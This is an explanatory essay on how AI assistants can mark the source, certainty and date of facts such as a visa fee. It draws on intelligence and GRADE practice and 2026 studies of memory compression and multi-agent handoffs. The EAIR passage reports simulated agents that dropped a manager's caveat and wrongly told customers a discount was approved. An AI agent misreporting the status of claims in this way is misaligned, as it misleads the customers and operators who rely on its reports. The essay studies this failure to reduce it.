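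Confidence levels haven't worked well in practice, according to NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and approved for release by ODNI in 2024. The paper found that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each level, analysts seemed to use "moderate" for most reports, and senior officials found the statements confusing. Critics also complained that the levels suggested more precision than they had.

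Part of the problem is that likelihood and confidence overlap, because poor sources should also make an analyst less sure of the conclusion. NIU gives the nonsensical example of forecasting that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then adding "we have low confidence in this judgment". In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for the probability that a judgement was right and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped the system.

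An assistant should therefore describe its source in words instead of adding a second rating. "67% likely, moderate confidence" leaves the traveller to guess what "moderate" means. "Probably $60, but I haven't looked it up" explains the doubt and suggests looking up the figure.

NIU's paper also gives its information cutoff date, April 30, 2019, so anyone who read it on its release could see that its information was five years old. A single date works reasonably well for a short paper whose authors chose and reviewed their sources, but less well for a language model, whose knowledge is much more uneven.

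Medical guideline panels often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome, such as pain or survival, separately and give reasons for raising or lowering the rating, according to a summary in HIFA's *BMJ* (2025). An assistant should also treat each claim in an answer separately, since an itinerary may give a museum's current address but an outdated fee.

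The panel then decides how strongly to recommend a treatment. *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) lists the quality of the evidence as one consideration, along with the balance of good and bad effects, patients' values and the use of resources. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the current rules, low-certainty evidence leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

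An assistant can also express uncertainty about a fact while giving firm advice based on it, as in "The fee may have gone up from $60, so bring $100 in cash." This advice is reasonable because carrying extra cash is little trouble, and it can help the traveller even if nobody can check the fee before the trip.

GRADE also has standard wording for each level of certainty. Reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that the effects are "very uncertain". *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a medical review that sets out this wording, lists five factors behind the ratings: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias.

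Age isn't one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty. That makes sense for many treatments, because a drug's effect on the body doesn't usually change as the trial gets older. But it makes GRADE's wording a poor fit for visa fees. "The visa probably costs $60" could be based on an official figure from 2023 or a rumour from yesterday, and the traveller should check them in different ways.

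Journalists usually name whoever made a claim and let readers judge the source. Newell and colleagues labelled these attributions in 1,008 political news articles, according to *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a paper about a tool for checking AI memory. They marked the source, the words that signal an attribution, and the claim itself. In "The consulate said the fee is $80", these are "The consulate", "said" and "the fee is $80".

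Attribution also works well for assistants, because a traveller knows what a consulate is and doesn't need a reliability score for it. But attribution doesn't require a date. A newspaper article usually has a publication date, which gives readers a rough idea of when the consulate made its statement. An assistant writes its answer when the user asks, so it should include the date of the statement: "The consulate announced on October 1 that the fee is $80."

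### What the notice should contain

The table shows four ways to present a recalled $60 fee.

| Type | Example | What the traveller learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I can make mistakes. Check important information." | Nothing specific to the fee | Which claim to check, why and where |
| Hedge | "I think the visa costs $60." | The fee may be wrong | Why it may be wrong |
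| Dated claim | "The visa cost $60 in my training data, which ends in June 2026." | The fee may be at least several months old | Whether it is likely to have changed |
| Dated claim with a reason and a place to check | "The visa cost $60 in my training data, which ends in June 2026. I haven't looked it up, and consulates raise fees from time to time, so check the consulate's fee page before you bring cash." | Why the fee may be wrong and what to do | The fee's exact age |

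The last version is the most useful when the traveller has to pay in cash. Google PAIR gives a similar example for a running app used after 6 p.m. It recommends telling the runner that the suggested routes don't take street lighting into account, rather than giving a vague warning to be careful. The runner can then choose a road they know is well lit. This is design advice, not an experimental result.

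Saying where to check also makes checking easier. Suppose a direct link to the fee page cuts the cost of a check from $1 to 20 cents. With $2 at stake, the threshold for checking falls from 50% to 10%, which is below the 31% risk, so the traveller should now check. A link can therefore make a notice useful when it would otherwise only add clutter. The assistant needs to be sure the link leads to the right page, since an invented or outdated link would make the check fail.

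The full version is long for a simple question. If the traveller is only comparing destinations, the assistant could write "about $60 when I last had information, but fees change" and give the details on request. Google PAIR suggests offering extra detail to people who want it. For a product with both speech and a screen, it suggests showing the explanation on the screen instead of speaking it. Even then, the assistant should say aloud that the fee may have changed, because a driver may not see the screen until later.

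An assistant's wording should match the basis for its claim. If the number came from the traveller, the assistant could write, "Your budget file lists $60, but I haven't compared that with the consulate's current fee." If the number is an estimate, it could write, "I estimate $60, from a $50 fee in 2020 plus 3% a year." If the number came from an old page, it could write, "The newest page I found is from December 2023 and lists $60." These sentences are about as short as a hedge and much more informative.

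An assistant should put the date next to the figure, ideally in the same sentence, so that anyone who copies the figure is likely to copy the date too. In a long itinerary, it can put a short note beside the visa fee and another beside the museum's opening hours, but the mountain's height doesn't need one. If several figures came from the same source, one sentence before the group is enough.

### When an assistant's memory drops the basis

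Wording that makes a claim's basis clear in one conversation may be lost by the next. Some assistants save facts from earlier conversations, and a model often shortens them to save space. Kwon's *FACTWASH* opens with an example in which a user mentions that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The system stores that Alice "was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026", and software later gives her access she shouldn't have. The stored version adds a precise date, but the only evidence for the promotion is still a rumour.

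Kwon found that 55% of faulty memory entries from conversations containing hearsay had lost a hedge or a source, compared with 7% of those from business email. Developers should therefore test with their own kind of data before assuming they have this problem.

The same thing can happen with a claim that was true when somebody made it. For *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) wrote conversations in which Alice was an administrator at first but later lost that status. If the conversation mentioned the change, two memory products updated their records, and an AI agent that controlled access made no mistakes. If the change happened elsewhere, both products still recorded Alice as an administrator, with nothing to show how old that information was. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. Each figure comes from only 16 requests in invented conversations,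 so these results don't show how often this happens in real products.

The wording of a stored claim strongly affected the agents' decisions. Four of five models wrongly granted as many requests when the record said "Alice is reportedly an admin" as when it stated the claim flatly. "Probably" worked much better, though three of the models still granted some requests. A separate "unverified" label was unreliable, and telling models to distrust the record made them refer every decision to a person, even when the record was right. When Kwon gave three of the models an official directory to check, all three made the right decision every time. This suggests that a traveller's assistant should store the address of the consulate's page with the fee, so it can check the fee again.

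In August 2026, Kwon tested which ways of writing a source and a doubt survive when a model compresses an assistant's memory (*Explicit, Not Longer*, 2026). Kwon wrote each of 60 invented claims, on seven kinds of subject, in two ways, with the same source and degree of certainty. One version put the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, as in "The visa costs $60 (per a travel forum; unconfirmed)". The other put them on their own labelled lines, such as "SOURCE: travel forum" and "CERTAINTY: unconfirmed".

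A model then had to compress the claim and seven unrelated notes into a total of 25 or 12 words. Another copy of the model, which saw only the compressed memory, judged whether the claim was stated as a fact, stated with some doubt or a source, or left out.

| Model and set of claims | Doubt or source survived with labels | Survived in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, original 60 claims | 30.3% | 14.4% |
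| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original 60 claims | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% |

Labels improved survival by about 15 percentage points in all three tests. Before running the third test, Kwon published the prediction and the criterion for success. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. It dropped about half of each kind entirely.

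To find out why labels helped, Kwon tried four other formats. Adding a meaningless sentence didn't help either model, so the benefit didn't come from length. Labeling previously unlabeled lines improved survival by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Writing the source and doubt as full sentences helped Haiku by 12.5 points but did almost nothing for Sonnet. A developer should therefore label the information explicitly and test the format on the model that will compress it.

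Labels worked poorly when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said a company's Helsinki office managed a client, but the account plan listed the Berlin office. Both sources had to fit in a single "source" field, and the model often left out the disagreement. A developer could allow several entries, each with its own source, though Kwon didn't test this.

The study has other limits. Kwon wrote all the claims, used two models from one company, and reports only small effects when word limits were looser. Kwon's proposed format includes an "as of" field, but the study didn't test what happens to dates, because the test notes contained only a claim, a source and a degree of certainty. That field would add the age of the evidence, which is missing from the evidentials Kwon compares the labels to.

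### Passing claims between agents

Losses can add up when one AI agent passes a claim to another. If the source or doubt survived each step independently at Sonnet's rates, it would survive three steps 18% of the time with labels and 7% with brackets. Real systems may do better because they usually allow more than Kwon's 12 or 25 words, but labels alone don't solve the problem.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, observed similar losses in a simulated company where AI agents summarised a sales meeting, updated a customer database and wrote to the customer. In one run, a finance manager had said they personally favoured an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hadn't approved it. The first summary left out this caveat, the database entry listed the request as reviewed, and the final email presented the discount as approved.

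Across runs with ten models, 137 of 146 first summaries (94%) misstated how tentative the original remark was. Three of those summaries misstated whether the company had approved the discount, compared with 43 of 150 database records. Of the 150 runs, 38 (25%) ended with an email wrongly telling the customer that the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Losing the doubt in the first summary may have made it easier for later agents to treat the discount as settled.

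The decision most often changed first in the database's status field. Labels therefore need suitable values as well as names. If a "status" field offers only "reviewed" or "approved", an agent has nowhere to record that one manager likes the idea. A field for the age of a visa fee should accept "unknown", or an agent may fill it with the date it saved the note.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information. The agent that receives the claim has to decide whether to trust it, check it or ask the user, and it needs the basis to make that decision. For the visa fee, a useful record could look like this:

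| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A tourist visa costs $60 |
| Source | Consulate's fee page, with its address |
| Date the fee took effect | Unknown |
| Date the assistant read the page | December 4, 2026 |
| Conflicting information | The traveller's friend paid $80 in November |

Software can check whether an agent has left any of these fields blank. Ordinary prose is harder to check because people express doubt and attribution in many ways. When Kwon tested a word list on text written by other people, it found 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. *FACTWASH* also checks whether a date has disappeared, but Kwon had no outside data to test this.

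If another agent books the traveller's trip in January, it should use this record to look up the fee again and resolve the conflict before telling the traveller how much cash to bring. If it can't, it should pass on both figures with their sources and dates.
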